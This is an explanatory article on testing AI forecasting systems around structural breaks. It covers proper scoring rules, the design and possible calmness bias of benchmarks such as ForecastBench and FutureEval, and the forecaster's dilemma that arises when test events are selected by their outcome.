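# Testing AI forecasters across structural breaks

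## Forecasts, scores and structural breaks

A machine forecaster is an AI system that assigns probabilities to future events, or a probability distribution to a future value such as next month's inflation. People now use these systems to forecast elections, prices, epidemics and wars. To test one, an evaluator collects many of its forecasts, waits for the outcomes (or looks them up, if the questions concern the past), scores each forecast against its outcome, and averages the scores.

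On that measure, several of the best AI systems are statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, the people with the best records in forecasting tournaments, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026). In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) compared ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. The professionals did better, but by a margin far too small to distinguish from luck.

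Such an average doesn't show how well a forecaster does when the world changes. A structural break is a lasting change in the process that generates the data, after which past regularities no longer hold. A calm period is one in which they do hold and simple extrapolation works well. Breaks are rare, so a test with thousands of questions can look thorough yet contain hardly any breaks. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, describes the open task as learning how success on traditional questions decays on other kinds. One of his cases is progress in AI, which top forecasters, both human and machine, have underestimated year after year.

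### Three kinds of machine forecaster

The systems behind those results are language models with access to search. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) counts a system as a forecaster of this kind if a language model contributes to a prediction that someone can later score. The simplest version is one prompt and one answer. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a more elaborate system, built at the investment firm Bridgewater. Several copies of a language model search the news independently, each choosing its next query based on the last results, and each gives a probability. A supervising copy then looks for points on which the others disagree, searches further to settle them, and produces a single probability. A statistical correction then moves this number away from 50%, because language models hedge and may answer 60%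 where 85% would be right.

That last step corrects forecasts for being too cautious, which is reasonable on questions like those used to tune it. Just after a structural break, however, the caution may have been right, so the correction is somewhat suspect there.

Time-series foundation models are large networks that engineers pretrain on many numerical series (sales, web traffic, temperatures) and then apply to new series without further training. *TimesFM-3* (Jain and Sen, 2026) describes Google Research's current model, which has 330 million parameters and was pretrained on more than a trillion real and synthetic data points. The model splits a series' history into patches of 32 steps and forecasts the whole period in one pass. It can also take in related series and known future events, such as a shop's planned promotions, but not news reports. For each future step it gives nine quantiles,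 from the 10th to the 90th percentile. The outcome should stay below the 90th percentile nine times in ten. The model gives no quantiles outside that range, so users have to guess how bad the worst 5% of cases might be.

AI weather models forecast the whole atmosphere, which is harder to predict but much more stable. Lang and Magnusson explain in *AIFS ENS becomes operational* that these models train on past analyses, each a best estimate of the state of the atmosphere at one moment, and learn to step from one analysis to the next. To forecast, a model starts from the present state and feeds each prediction back in as the starting point for the next. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs such a model, the AIFS, beside its older physics-based one. In July 2025 it added an ensemble version, which produces 51 slightly different forecasts whose spread shows the range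 of possible weather (ECMWF, 2025), and it upgraded the system the following May (ECMWF, 2026). ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback* reports that the AIFS's errors are 5 to 15% lower than the physics-based model's for most variables, out to 15 days.

### Breaks, tail events and shocks

Econometricians studied structural breaks long before there were machine forecasters. *Forecasting with breaks* (Clements and Hendry, 2006) treats a break as a permanent change in the parameters of a model. Such a change need not be a disaster. *Forecasting in the Presence of Instabilities* (Rossi, 2021), a long survey of the subject, opens with a standard example, the Great Moderation, when several large economic aggregates began to fluctuate much less around the mid-1980s. A forecaster that had set its error margins using data from the 1970s would have stated margins far too wide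 after the change.

Of all structural breaks, shifts in the average level of a series harm forecasts most. Suppose an economy that used to grow by 3% a year now grows by 1%, but a model's forecasts keep returning to 3%. They will be two percentage points too high on average until someone changes the model. If other features of the process change but the average doesn't, the errors get larger, but some forecasts are too high and others too low.

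A tail event is a rare, extreme outcome, and it can come from a process that has not changed. An exceptionally violent tropical cyclone obeys the same physics as mild weather. Forecasters can still get such events wrong. The AIFS predicts the tracks of cyclones substantially better than the physics model does but, as ECMWF notes, tends to under-predict their intensity. More history helps with tail events because it contains more cyclones, but after a structural break, data from before the break contributes to forecast errors.

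After a one-off shock passes, the old process resumes. The lockdowns of 2020, when output collapsed and then rebounded, are the natural example, though an imperfect one. Ng (2021), in *Modeling Macroeconomic Variations after COVID-19*, points out that an economist can treat those months as outliers, as a shift in the distribution of familiar shocks, or as the arrival of a new kind of shock. Ng takes the last view and uses COVID indicators to remove the pandemic's effect from the data. The economy's responses to ordinary shocks are then similar to those from before 2020, while its responses to COVID are much larger and shorter-lived. On this reading, the pandemic was a shock and not a structural break. But nobody in April 2020 had the later data, and Ng also observes that those few months left many older forecasting models inadequate. Classifying an episode as a shock or a break therefore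 depends partly on hindsight, which makes it harder to test forecasters at breaks.

Rossi shows that a break in the parameters a researcher cares about is neither necessary nor sufficient for a change in forecasting performance. A coefficient can shift with little effect on the forecasts if the variable it multiplies barely moves. Forecasts can also get worse while the coefficients stay the same, for example if the noise doubles. Rossi therefore advises examining the forecasts over time rather than the parameters.

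Whether a break comes before or after the forecast date also matters, because adapting to a past break and leaving room for a future one are separate abilities to test. Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory (2026), in *Foundation or Formula?*, tested TimesFM-3 on artificial series, some of which jump to a new level by ten times the size of the usual noise. They placed the jump 70% of the way through the history that each method received, because, they argued, no method can forecast a jump that comes after the forecast date. That is surely right for a single series that jumps without warning. In the world, however, a language model may read that a government is preparing a lockdown, and even a forecaster with no warning can leave some probability for a jump of unknown date. To measure adaptation, *Position* (2026), a polemic against universal time-series models, proposes counting how many data points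 a model needs after a break before its error returns to a baseline level.

### How to score a forecast

For a yes-or-no question the usual measure is the Brier score. If $p$ is the stated probability and $y$ is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it does not, then

$$\text{Brier} = (p-y)^2 .$$

Lower is better, as with every score below. A forecaster that always answers 50% gets 0.25 every time. In the summer of 2026, Alexander reports, top forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous prize problems in mathematics, within the year. AI did solve one, and a 5% forecast therefore scores $(0.05-1)^2$, or about 0.90, close to the worst possible. (A single miss of this kind proves little. One in twenty events with a true 5% chance will happen.)

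The logarithmic score is minus the logarithm of the probability, or for numerical outcomes the probability density, that the forecaster gave to what actually happened:

$$\text{Log score} = -\log p(y) .$$

The same 5% forecast has a logarithmic score of 3.0, using natural logarithms. A 0.1% forecast would have scored 6.9, and a forecast of zero would have scored infinity, whereas the Brier score can never exceed 1.

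Both scores are proper, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting what it believes. For the Brier score a line of algebra is enough to see why. If the forecaster believes the chance is $q$ and states $p$, it expects to score

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q) ,$$

and this is smallest when $p=q$. The leftover term $q(1-q)$ is worth remembering. It measures how uncertain the event itself is, and no honesty or skill removes it. A forecaster's raw score can therefore get worse in a crisis simply because the questions got harder.

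For numerical forecasts the counterpart is the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, define it as

$$\text{CRPS} = \int \left(F(x) - \mathbf{1}\{y \le x\}\right)^2 dx ,$$

where $F(x)$ is the probability that the forecast gives to an outcome of $x$ or less, and the second term is 1 if the outcome did fall there and 0 otherwise. In other words, take every possible threshold, ask whether the outcome will be below it, compute the Brier score of that answer, and add them all up. The result is in the units of the forecast. If the forecast is a single number, the CRPS is just the absolute error, as *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2020) notes.

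Suppose one forecaster is certain that inflation will be 2%, and another thinks 2% and 9% are equally likely. If inflation comes in at 2%, the certain forecaster gets a CRPS of 0 and the divided one 1.75. If it comes in at 9%, the certain forecaster gets 7 and the divided one 1.75. The divided forecaster accepts a worse score at 2% in exchange for a better one at 9%, which improves the expected score if the chance of 9% is above one in four. Unlike the log score, the CRPS also improves when a forecast puts probability near the outcome but not on it, according to *Predictive Inference Based on Markov Chain Monte Carlo Output* (2016).

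Pinball loss is the score of a single quantile. For a quantile at level $\tau$ with stated value $q_\tau$,

$$\text{Pinball} = \max\{\tau(y-q_\tau),\ (1-\tau)(q_\tau-y)\} .$$

If a forecast puts the 90th percentile at 100, an outcome of 110 gives a loss of $0.9\times10=9$, and an outcome of 90 gives a loss of $0.1\times10=1$. This asymmetry makes the score proper for a quantile, because the expected loss is lowest at the value that outcomes exceed one time in ten. Averaging the loss over all levels and doubling it gives the CRPS. Ebrahim and colleagues average the loss over the nine quantiles of TimesFM-3, then put series of different sizes on one scale by dividing by the average error, within the known history, of a forecast that repeats the last value (or last year's value, for seasonal data).

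Under a proper score, the true distribution gets the best average score in the long run. But Waghmare and Ziegel stress that different proper scores can rank two wrong forecasters differently, even with unlimited data. Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) found such a disagreement in *Is Capability a Liability?*. On long-range forecasts in a simulated world, more capable language models did better by the Brier score and worse by the CRPS.

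A forecaster is calibrated if events happen as often as the stated probabilities imply, so about 10% of the events given a 10% probability should happen. Calibration is not enough by itself, because a forecaster can achieve it by stating the historical frequency every time, which tells nobody anything new. Xu and colleagues describe the usual aim as making forecasts as sharp, or concentrated, as possible while keeping them calibrated. Calibration over a whole test can also hide a failure in part of it. Suppose the events given a 10% probability happen 8% of the time in calm weeks and 48% of the time in break weeks. If one week in twenty is a break week, the overall frequency is exactly 10%.

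A baseline is a simple forecast used for comparison, such as "no change" or the historical frequency, and skill is how far a forecaster's expected score beats the baseline's. The comparison helps account for difficulty, since hard questions worsen the baseline's score too. Many evaluators report skill as a ratio of the two scores, but *Local scale invariance and robustness of proper scoring rules* (2019) warns that such skill scores are in general improper even when the underlying score is proper. Using the difference between the scores avoids this problem, because the forecaster's stated forecast can't change the baseline's score.

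### Two forecasters and a few bad weeks

Two hypothetical forecasters, A and B, answer yes-or-no questions every week. Most weeks are calm, but a few are break weeks, which fall just after a structural break, before either forecaster has adapted. The events in question happen 11% of the time in calm weeks and 37% of the time in break weeks. The baseline always answers 11%, the calm-week frequency.

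| Average Brier score | Calm weeks | Break weeks | Test with 5% break weeks | Test with 10% break weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster A | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.0775 | 0.105 |
| Forecaster B | 0.08 | 0.25 | 0.0885 | 0.097 |
| Baseline | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.110 | 0.120 |

A wins when 5% of weeks are break weeks, and B wins when 10% are. If $w$ is the share of break weeks, the two scores are equal when $0.05+0.55w = 0.08+0.17w$, which gives a $w$ of about 8%. In a one-year test, A wins if there are four break weeks and B wins if there are five. One week can therefore decide the ranking, and the evaluator does not choose how many break weeks the year contains. Even if every week had the same independent 5% chance of being a break week, about one year in eight would contain five or more and one in fourteen would contain none. Real break weeks come in runs, so their number varies even more from year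 to year.

A forecaster that answers 50% to every question scores 0.25, the same as B in break weeks. B can therefore beat A without understanding the new situation, because A is confidently wrong.

A is still the better choice if 5% of future weeks are break weeks and an error does the same harm in any week. If errors in break weeks do more than about 1.6 times the harm, B is the better choice, even at 5%. There is some evidence that A's pattern occurs in real systems. *Do Time Series Foundation Model Benchmarks Hide Regime-Dependent Failures?* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports traffic-speed errors of 3 miles per hour overall and up to 11 while traffic switches between flowing and jammed.

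The share of calm weeks in a test affects measured skill separately from rank. In calm weeks alone, A beats the baseline by 0.05, but when 5% of weeks are break weeks its lead is 0.0325, so the calm test overstates A's skill by about half. The calm test slightly understates B's skill, giving a lead of 0.02 rather than the 0.0215 found with break weeks included. Too much calm in a test therefore overstates the skill only of forecasters whose lead over the baseline shrinks or turns negative when the old regularities fail. Evidence is needed to determine whether current tests contain more calm than the periods in which people will rely on the forecasts, and whether today's machine forecasters resemble A or B.

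## Checking how much calm a benchmark contains

The amount of calm in a benchmark depends mainly on where its organisers get their questions and how long those questions run. ForecastBench, FutureEval, Prophet Arena and LEAF all test language models on recent events, but their organisers made quite different choices.

### How the organisers choose and score questions

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench in rounds of 500 questions. Half are market questions, which come from four platforms where people bet on events or estimate their chances. The other half are dataset questions, which software writes from templates using databases of armed conflict, economic indicators, share prices and Wikipedia pages. A pseudonymous analyst, Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, recomputed the market scores from the benchmark's public files. With each market question, the forecaster receives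 the platform's price from ten days before the forecast is due (a price of 0.30 amounts to a 30% chance). The score is the forecaster's Brier score minus the market's own on the due date. If $m$ is the market price on that date, then

$$a = (p-y)^2 - (m-y)^2 ,$$

so a forecaster with a negative average has beaten the market. The leaderboard turns the average, $\bar a$, into a "Brier Index" on which higher is better:

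$$\text{Index} = 100\left(1-\sqrt{\bar a + C}\right) .$$

Here $C$ is the market's average Brier score over the resolved market questions. The overall score is the plain mean of the market and dataset scores.

FutureEval is a series of seasonal tournaments on Metaculus, an online forecasting platform. In spring 2026, as Metaculus describes, staff released questions one at a time and gave the bots 90 minutes to answer each. Ten professional forecasters answered 99 of the 297 scored questions, mostly a random sample, and the bots could not see their answers. Metaculus compares the two teams by the probability that each gave to what actually happened:

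$$\text{Head-to-head} = 100 \ln\left(\frac{p_{\text{bots}}}{p_{\text{pros}}}\right) .$$

A negative score means the professionals did better. The score is the difference between two logarithmic scores, so it should penalize large misses heavily. But the platform rejects numerical forecasts that put almost no probability within a question's permitted range, so bots are not penalized for their worst ones, as Metaculus acknowledges.

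Prophet Arena takes its questions from Kalshi, a US prediction market. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team adds 20 events a day, picking them for popularity, variety and how often they recur. Every model gets the same news and market prices, and it forecasts each event several times before the event resolves. The main measure is the Brier score, with the market price as the baseline.

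*LEAF* (Tan, Parmar and colleagues, 2026), from Google and the University of Virginia, covers shares, commodities, weather, electricity demand and events on the prediction market Polymarket. It gives each model past values, where these exist, and news that search agents have collected under a date limit. The test periods fall after the models' training cutoffs, but the search happens afterwards, so LEAF is closer to a backtest than a live test. The overall score is the average of nine task scores, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

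### The latest standings

Wilson reports that in FutureEval's summer 2026 season, the professionals finished ahead of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, which means they gave the actual outcomes about 0.3% more probability in relative terms. The p-value was 0.935, so two equally good teams would show a gap at least this large about 93% of the time. In the second quarter of 2025, the gap had been 20 points. Individually, though, four of the ten professionals beat every bot.

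The spring result was nearly as close, with the professionals ahead by an average of 1.25 points. They did better on 64% of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. Forecaster A in the earlier example also won often by a little and occasionally lost by a lot. The published analysis doesn't link the professionals' larger losses to structural breaks.

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute judged the top system on ForecastBench, from the company Cassi AI, to be level with superforecasters (a one-sided test of equal accuracy gave p = 0.41). Entries from xAI and Google DeepMind were also statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. According to Dominus's figures for August, Cassi had an index of 76.6 on market questions, compared with 75.6 for the superforecasters.

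Dominus also calculated that a forecaster that submitted the market price it was shown would score 70.93. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the market, and none did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests. Cassi and the superforecasters came closest to significantly beating it. The near parity between the best humans and the best machine on these questions therefore means that both did slightly better than a price available to everyone, by margins that might be luck.

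In Prophet Arena's published results, which cover events that resolved before 11 October 2025, GPT-5 had a Brier score of 0.184 and the market 0.187, a difference well within the margin of error. In LEAF, Claude Opus 5 with access to news beat two time-series foundation models at forecasting hourly weather and electricity, while most other language models only matched them. Repeating the last value beat every model on share prices.

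Results are similar in the Metaculus Cup, where bots compete openly against human forecasters. Bots held five of the top ten places on 20 August 2026, according to *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026). De Neufville works with the AI forecasting company Preseen but cautions that such contests are closer to exhibition matches than to strict comparisons.

### What the questions are about

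| Benchmark | Subjects | How far ahead |
|---|---|---|
| ForecastBench | Half from forecasting platforms, half from databases on conflict, economics, shares and Wikipedia | One week to ten years, but mostly short among those resolved |
| FutureEval, spring 2026 | Economics, politics, technology, health, sport and many others | Under five months |
| Prophet Arena, to October 2025 | 76% sports, 8% entertainment, 7% politics, 9% other | From three hours before the event resolves |
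| LEAF | Shares, commodities, electricity, weather, Polymarket events | Mostly 3 or 7 days; up to six months for some shares |

ForecastBench's mix of questions used to be more lopsided. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a table of 6,402 early questions, of which 3,220 came from ACLED, a database of armed conflict. The questions from databases followed a few templates, and many were about whether conflict in some region would increase. Each round now has 250 dataset questions and 250 market questions, and ACLED is one of five sources for the dataset questions. The market questions have a different weakness. Dominus found that half of them had a price within 0.05 of 0 or 1, which means that traders considered them almost settled.

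A question's subject is a poor guide to how calm it is. A dull-looking template about conflict deaths will capture the outbreak of a war if someone applies it to the right country in the right month. Sports outcomes are uncertain, but the rules and the general level of play hardly change from week to week, so past results remain a good guide to the odds. The market's Brier score was 0.187 on Prophet Arena and about 0.077 on ForecastBench, but Prophet Arena is harder in the way that a coin toss is hard to predict, with uncertain outcomes and stable odds. Yang and colleagues did check that their results held under a more even mix of subjects, but adding politics questions doesn't make a benchmark less calm if those questions come from quiet months.

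### Good Judgment's objections

The most persistent critic of ForecastBench is Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions to governments, charities and businesses. It has a commercial interest in the benchmark's results, but its arguments can be checked, and several are sound.

Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, from April 2026, points out that only a fraction of the questions have resolved and that these lean towards short horizons and dataset questions. Half of the overall score comes from data series with long histories, on which language models should do well. Some market questions are similar. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast*, its response to the parity announcement in July, cites "Will July 2026 be the warmest July on record?", which anyone can approach with climate records. The company maintains that clients ask about new situations with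 little data.

ForecastBench's human baseline is also fixed. The superforecasters answered once, in July 2024, and worked largely alone, whereas Good Judgment's own teams discuss and revise their forecasts. The human scores therefore don't measure how well people revise their forecasts after the world has changed, which is the ability that matters in a structural break.

The Forecasting Research Institute had acknowledged part of this in its July announcement. It warned that the comparison with 2024 becomes less reliable over time, and it planned a new round with superforecasters, new dataset questions and quantile questions for the autumn. But it defended the market questions, arguing that they often require judgement about novel, one-off events. Some superforecasters side with the critics. In a February 2026 survey, which Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*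 quotes, respondents expected AI to pass the benchmark by 2028, but many doubted that this would show better forecasting in general.

Good Judgment's remaining complaint is that models copy market prices. Forecasts from an older model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its prompt. The scoring rule partly addresses this because it scores forecasts on market questions relative to the market, so a model can't gain an advantage by copying the price. The institute told Dominus that it uses the price on the due date because the tournament's entrants have tools and could look up recent information.

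Copying the market price is a problem for anyone studying breaks, even if it gives a model no advantage. ForecastBench's own test models scored 51.5 on market questions without the price, barely above the 50 for always answering 50%. With the price they scored 68.1, still less than they would have got by submitting it unchanged. Such a model's score therefore mostly measures the market's behaviour. If the price is slow to reflect a break, a model that follows it will be slow too, and the benchmark will rate the two as equally good.

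### An audit of the resolved questions

Anyone who has a benchmark's resolved questions can directly measure how much calm it contains. They need each question's wording, forecast date, scheduled closing date and outcome, along with a crowd forecast or baseline from before the outcome. ForecastBench publishes nearly all of this, so Dominus could analyse 423,396 market forecasts without the organisers' help.

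The easiest check is to count how often "no change" was the right answer. Someone who has not seen the outcomes should write down the answer to each question that would be correct if the present situation continued. This is often No, but if the question is whether a prime minister will still be in office in June, no change means Yes. In FutureEval's spring season, 67% of the yes-or-no questions resolved No, close to the roughly 70% on Metaculus's main site. The share of No answers is only a rough substitute for this count, because nobody recorded which answer meant no change for each question.

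A high share doesn't make the questions easy. A forecaster who knew only that 33% of answers would be Yes, and always gave that probability, would get a Brier score of 0.22, not much better than the 0.25 for always answering 50%. But a high share does reward forecasters for favoring the status quo. The standard prompt for Metaculus's own bots tells them that good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo, "since the world changes slowly most of the time". That advice is sensible for the tournament's questions but wrong for the weeks after a break.

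For numerical questions, the auditor can divide the error of a last-value forecast by that forecast's typical error in earlier years. If the ratio stays close to 1 throughout the test, the period was ordinary.

The next step is to look at surprise, the gap between the outcome and what the crowd expected. If a market price $m$ is the true probability, its expected Brier score is $m(1-m)$. Adding up the actual and expected scores over a month's questions gives a useful ratio:

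$$R = \frac{\sum (y-m)^2}{\sum m(1-m)} .$$

If a market prices 100 questions at 5% and five of the events happen, $R$ is exactly 1. If fifteen happen, $R$ is about 2.9, and the market was badly wrong about something. A coin toss priced at 50% always gives a ratio of 1, so sports questions with well-judged odds can't be mistaken for upheaval, however uncertain they are. A thin or overconfident market can push $R$ above 1 without any break, so the auditor should compare each month with other months on the same platform. Prices on related questions also tend to be wrong together, which makes a high $R$ in a single month hard to interpret.

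ForecastBench shows why the ratio $R$ is worth computing. Between April and August 2026, the superforecasters' index on market questions fell from 80.3 to 75.6, although their forecasts and their lead over the market had not changed. Dominus traced the fall to a 37% rise in $C$. The newly resolved questions may have been more open to begin with, or events may have surprised the market more often. $C$ alone can't distinguish these explanations, but $R$ can, because more open questions raise both of its sums, while unexpected outcomes raise only the numerator.

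Forecasters' scores relative to the market also depend on the mix of questions. The average entrant did best relative to the market when prices were near 50% and worst when they were near 0% or 100%. The difference was 0.035, twice the superforecasters' lead.

The auditor should also report the whole distribution of surprises, because the average doesn't show how few large ones there are. About 125 of the 250 market questions in a typical ForecastBench round have prices within 0.05 of 0 or 1. If those prices are right, at most about six of the 125 should resolve against the market, which is very little evidence about how a forecaster handles unexpected outcomes.

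Another easy check is to compare the accuracy of old and current prices. On 3,175 ForecastBench questions, prices had a Brier score of 0.0767 on the day forecasts were due and 0.0843 ten days earlier, so the older prices were only about 10% less accurate by this measure. The gap should be much larger after a real break, so months in which it widens are worth checking for one.

Dates need checking because the same events can affect all the questions open in a given week. LEAF's test of share prices three days ahead has 1,380 forecasts, but they cover only 30 companies, with 46 forecasts each. A crash would hit all 30 together and would count as one episode. Paleka and colleagues expect that an event such as the COVID-19 pandemic would affect virtually every question of real-world relevance. It is therefore sensible to plot the questions by week, mark the known shocks, and count the separate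 shocks within the test and the forecasts made before and after each one. The human forecasts in ForecastBench all have the same forecast date, 21 July 2024.

Finally, the auditor should find the longest horizon with a reasonable number of scored forecasts. If breaks arrive at random, on average once every two years, a one-week question has about a 1% chance of spanning a break, a three-month question 12%, and a two-year question 63%. Short questions can still test adaptation if someone asks them soon after a break, but they give a forecaster little reason to allow for a future break.

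The horizons that organisers advertise can be longer than those of the questions scored so far. ForecastBench has questions that run for ten years, but they will contribute little to its scores until the 2030s. Of the 90 market questions that the superforecasters answered in 2024, 57 had resolved by August 2026. The other 33 presumably include most of the long ones, which allow the most time for the world to change. It's also important to measure each question's horizon to its scheduled closing date. A question about whether something will happen by 2034 can only have resolved already if it happened early or became impossible, so the few long questions scored so far are unrepresentative.

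### Scores around recent shocks

In April 2025, while FutureEval was running, the US government announced sweeping import tariffs and financial markets fell sharply. Metaculus found that the bots scored 20.03 points below the professionals that quarter, their worst result of any season, compared with 17.7 below in the quarter before. The tariffs may not explain the decline, because the two results are well within each other's margins of error and the quarterly figure is an average over three months of questions on every subject.

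The spring 2026 analysis divides the scores by season and type of question, not by week. To learn how the bots handled the tariffs, someone would have to separate the questions they answered before the announcement from those they answered afterwards, then compare both teams on each set. This looks feasible because Metaculus often shares its data with researchers, but the result would be noisy, with perhaps a hundred questions a quarter that both teams answered.

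In Prophet Arena, several of the leading models did better than the market when an event was far off, but the market overtook them as the event approached. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the market absorbing breaking news faster. They exclude forecasts from the last three hours because they consider these to depend more on access to news than on reasoning. That is reasonable for comparing models, but testing how a complete system copes with sudden change includes testing its access to news.

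Good Judgment offers two cases, both about US interest rates. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, futures prices shifted sharply towards the Federal Reserve ending its rate rises. The superforecasters barely changed their forecasts, and they were right. The second case is a Financial Times backtest that started in November 2024, in which an AI system only matched the market on rate decisions and relied heavily on market prices. Good Judgment reports that before the September 2025 cut, its superforecasters put the chance of a cut at 100%, while the market was in the low 90s and the AI was below 90% for a time. The company concludes that an AI anchored to market prices will overreact whenever the market does.

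These cases are weak evidence about breaks, though the claim may well be true. A forecast of 100% beats one of 92% by only 0.006 on the Brier score if the event happens, and gets the worst possible score if the event doesn't happen. In 2023, holding steady worked because the Federal Reserve kept raising rates despite the bank's collapse. If the Fed had stopped, holding steady would have been a serious mistake, and a single episode can't show whether the superforecasters would have noticed the difference.

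## Choosing test events without selecting on the outcome

Even if ordinary benchmarks contain few surprises, dropping the calm questions and scoring forecasters only on crises would favour whoever raises the most alarms, because the alarms that came to nothing would not count. People already judge forecasters this way. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) recall in *Forecaster's Dilemma* that after the 2008 financial crisis, the press celebrated the economists who had predicted it and credited them with superior ability. After the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake killed 309 people, an Italian court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter for not warning the public. The Supreme Court acquitted the scientists in 2015.

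### The forecaster's dilemma

Suppose many events each have a 10% chance of happening. An honest forecaster says 10% every time and an alarmist says 90%.

| Average Brier score | When the event happens | When it doesn't | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest forecaster (10%) | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Alarmist (90%) | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.73 |

If the evaluator keeps only the events that happened, an alarmist scores almost perfectly and an honest forecaster scores very badly, even though the honest forecaster gave the right probability. Lerch and colleagues call this the forecaster's dilemma, because a forecaster who knows that only disasters will count has to choose between an honest forecast and a good score.

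The same problem affects every proper score, and the proof is short. Let $g$ be the true probability density of the outcome, $S(f,y)$ a proper score for a forecast $f$, and $w(y)$ a weight that depends on the outcome. The expected weighted score is

$$\int w(y)\,S(f,y)\,g(y)\,dy \;=\; c\int S(f,y)\,\frac{w(y)\,g(y)}{c}\,dy , \qquad c=\int w(y)\,g(y)\,dy .$$

The right-hand side is $c$ times the expected score if the true density were $wg/c$. Because $S$ is proper, the forecaster does best by stating $wg/c$, which equals $g$ only if the weight is constant. Scoring only the crises means setting $w$ to 1 for a crisis and 0 for everything else. *Forecaster's Dilemma* points out that giving the other cases a score of zero ranks forecasters in the same order as deleting them.

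Milder weights have a milder version of the same effect. If an event has probability $q$ and the evaluator counts the cases where it happens $k$ times as heavily as the others, the best probability to state is

$$p = \frac{kq}{kq + 1 - q} .$$

An evaluator can't avoid the dilemma by keeping the calm cases and giving the crises extra weight. If crises count nine times as much as calm cases, a forecaster gets the best expected score by answering 50% for a crisis that has a 10% chance of happening.

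Lerch and colleagues also simulated the problem for numerical forecasts. Each outcome was the sum of a signal and noise. A perfect forecaster knew the signal, a second knew only the long-run distribution of outcomes, and an "extremist" knew the signal but made every forecast 2.5 standard deviations too high.

| Average score | CRPS, all cases | CRPS, highest 5% of outcomes only | Threshold-weighted CRPS, all cases |
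|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect forecaster | 0.46 | 0.96 | 0.018 |
| Long-run distribution | 0.57 | 1.48 | 0.019 |
| Extremist | 2.05 | 0.79 | 0.575 |

The extremist is by far the worst forecaster over all cases, yet wins on the highest 5% of outcomes. (The last column uses a score explained below.) When the signal is strong enough and there is little noise, the perfect forecaster wins even on the extreme cases. Selecting on the outcome therefore distorts the comparison most when outcomes are hard to predict, which is a problem for testing forecasts of crises.

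Selecting on the outcome also distorts calibration checks. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) explains that if an evaluator sorts pairs of forecasts and outcomes by outcome, even a calibrated forecaster will seem to have underestimated the extremes. So if a model's forecasts were too low in the worst months, that doesn't show that anything is wrong with the model.

An evaluator also should not use the surprise ratio $R$ to choose what to score, although it is useful for describing a benchmark. Suppose a market correctly prices 100 independent questions a week at 5%. In about one week in sixteen, nine or more of the events will happen by luck alone. Those weeks will have a high $R$ and look like breaks, and a forecaster that always predicts 10% will beat the market in all of them.

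### Selecting by what was known beforehand

An evaluator can still focus a test on high-risk periods if the selection rule uses only information available on the as-of date. The weight given to each event is then fixed before the outcome, so it multiplies the expected score of every possible forecast for that event by the same number, and the honest forecast still has the best expected score.

A rule for choosing test cases might pick every question asked while stock-market volatility was above the 95th percentile of its previous ten years, or every country on a conflict watch list published before the forecast. The evaluator then has to keep every case the rule picks, including those in which nothing happened. A test of economic forecasts can include February 2020 if it also includes the opening months of other outbreaks that looked similar at the time, such as the 2009 flu pandemic. Similarly,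 a test of interest-rate forecasts should include the failure of Silicon Valley Bank, after which the Federal Reserve kept raising rates, just as it would include a bank failure that ended the increases.

Testing adaptation to a break is easier, because the break has already happened when the forecaster answers. Everyone knew in April 2020 that lockdowns had begun, so an evaluator can pick that month and ask what output would do next. But the break must have been visible at the time. Economists identified the Great Moderation only years after it began, so a test that starts in its first month uses hindsight.

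The main drawback of this approach is that it misses breaks that came without warning. It also needs many more cases. If one flagged period in eight leads to a crisis, an evaluator who wants ten crises needs about eighty flagged periods. Hindsight can still influence the choice of rule, since anyone designing a test today knows that the 2008 crisis began with mortgages and may pick a mortgage indicator for that reason. It is safer to use a warning list published at the time, or at least to settle the rule before looking at any scores and apply it to every country and year.

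Evaluators can also select test events by the forecast, for instance by checking every case in which a model predicted a record. *Forecaster's Dilemma* endorses this for calibration, because a calibrated forecaster's predictions should be right on average whatever value they take. But this method leaves out every crisis that the model failed to predict. In a contest, a forecaster could also avoid difficult cases by never predicting anything extreme.

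### Fixed thresholds and the threshold-weighted CRPS

The evaluator can instead keep every case and change the question. For example, the evaluator can take a high threshold from earlier history, such as the previous record, and score the probability each forecaster gives to exceeding it. False alarms still count because the calm cases stay in. However, most of the answers will be easy Nos, and the score doesn't measure how far the outcome went past the threshold. Old thresholds can also stop being extreme after a structural break. If inflation settles at 8% after decades at 2%, inflation above 5% is normal.

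The threshold-weighted CRPS, which Gneiting and Ranjan proposed in 2011, also measures the size of the exceedance. The ordinary CRPS adds up Brier scores over all possible thresholds, and the weighted version multiplies each of them by a weight $w(z)$ that the evaluator chooses beforehand:

$$\text{twCRPS} = \int w(z)\,\left(F(z)-\mathbf{1}\{y\le z\}\right)^2 dz .$$

If only values above $t$ matter, the evaluator sets $w(z)$ to 1 above $t$ and 0 below, so the integral starts at $t$. This gives the same score as replacing every value below $t$ with $t$, in both the forecast and the outcome, and then computing the ordinary CRPS.

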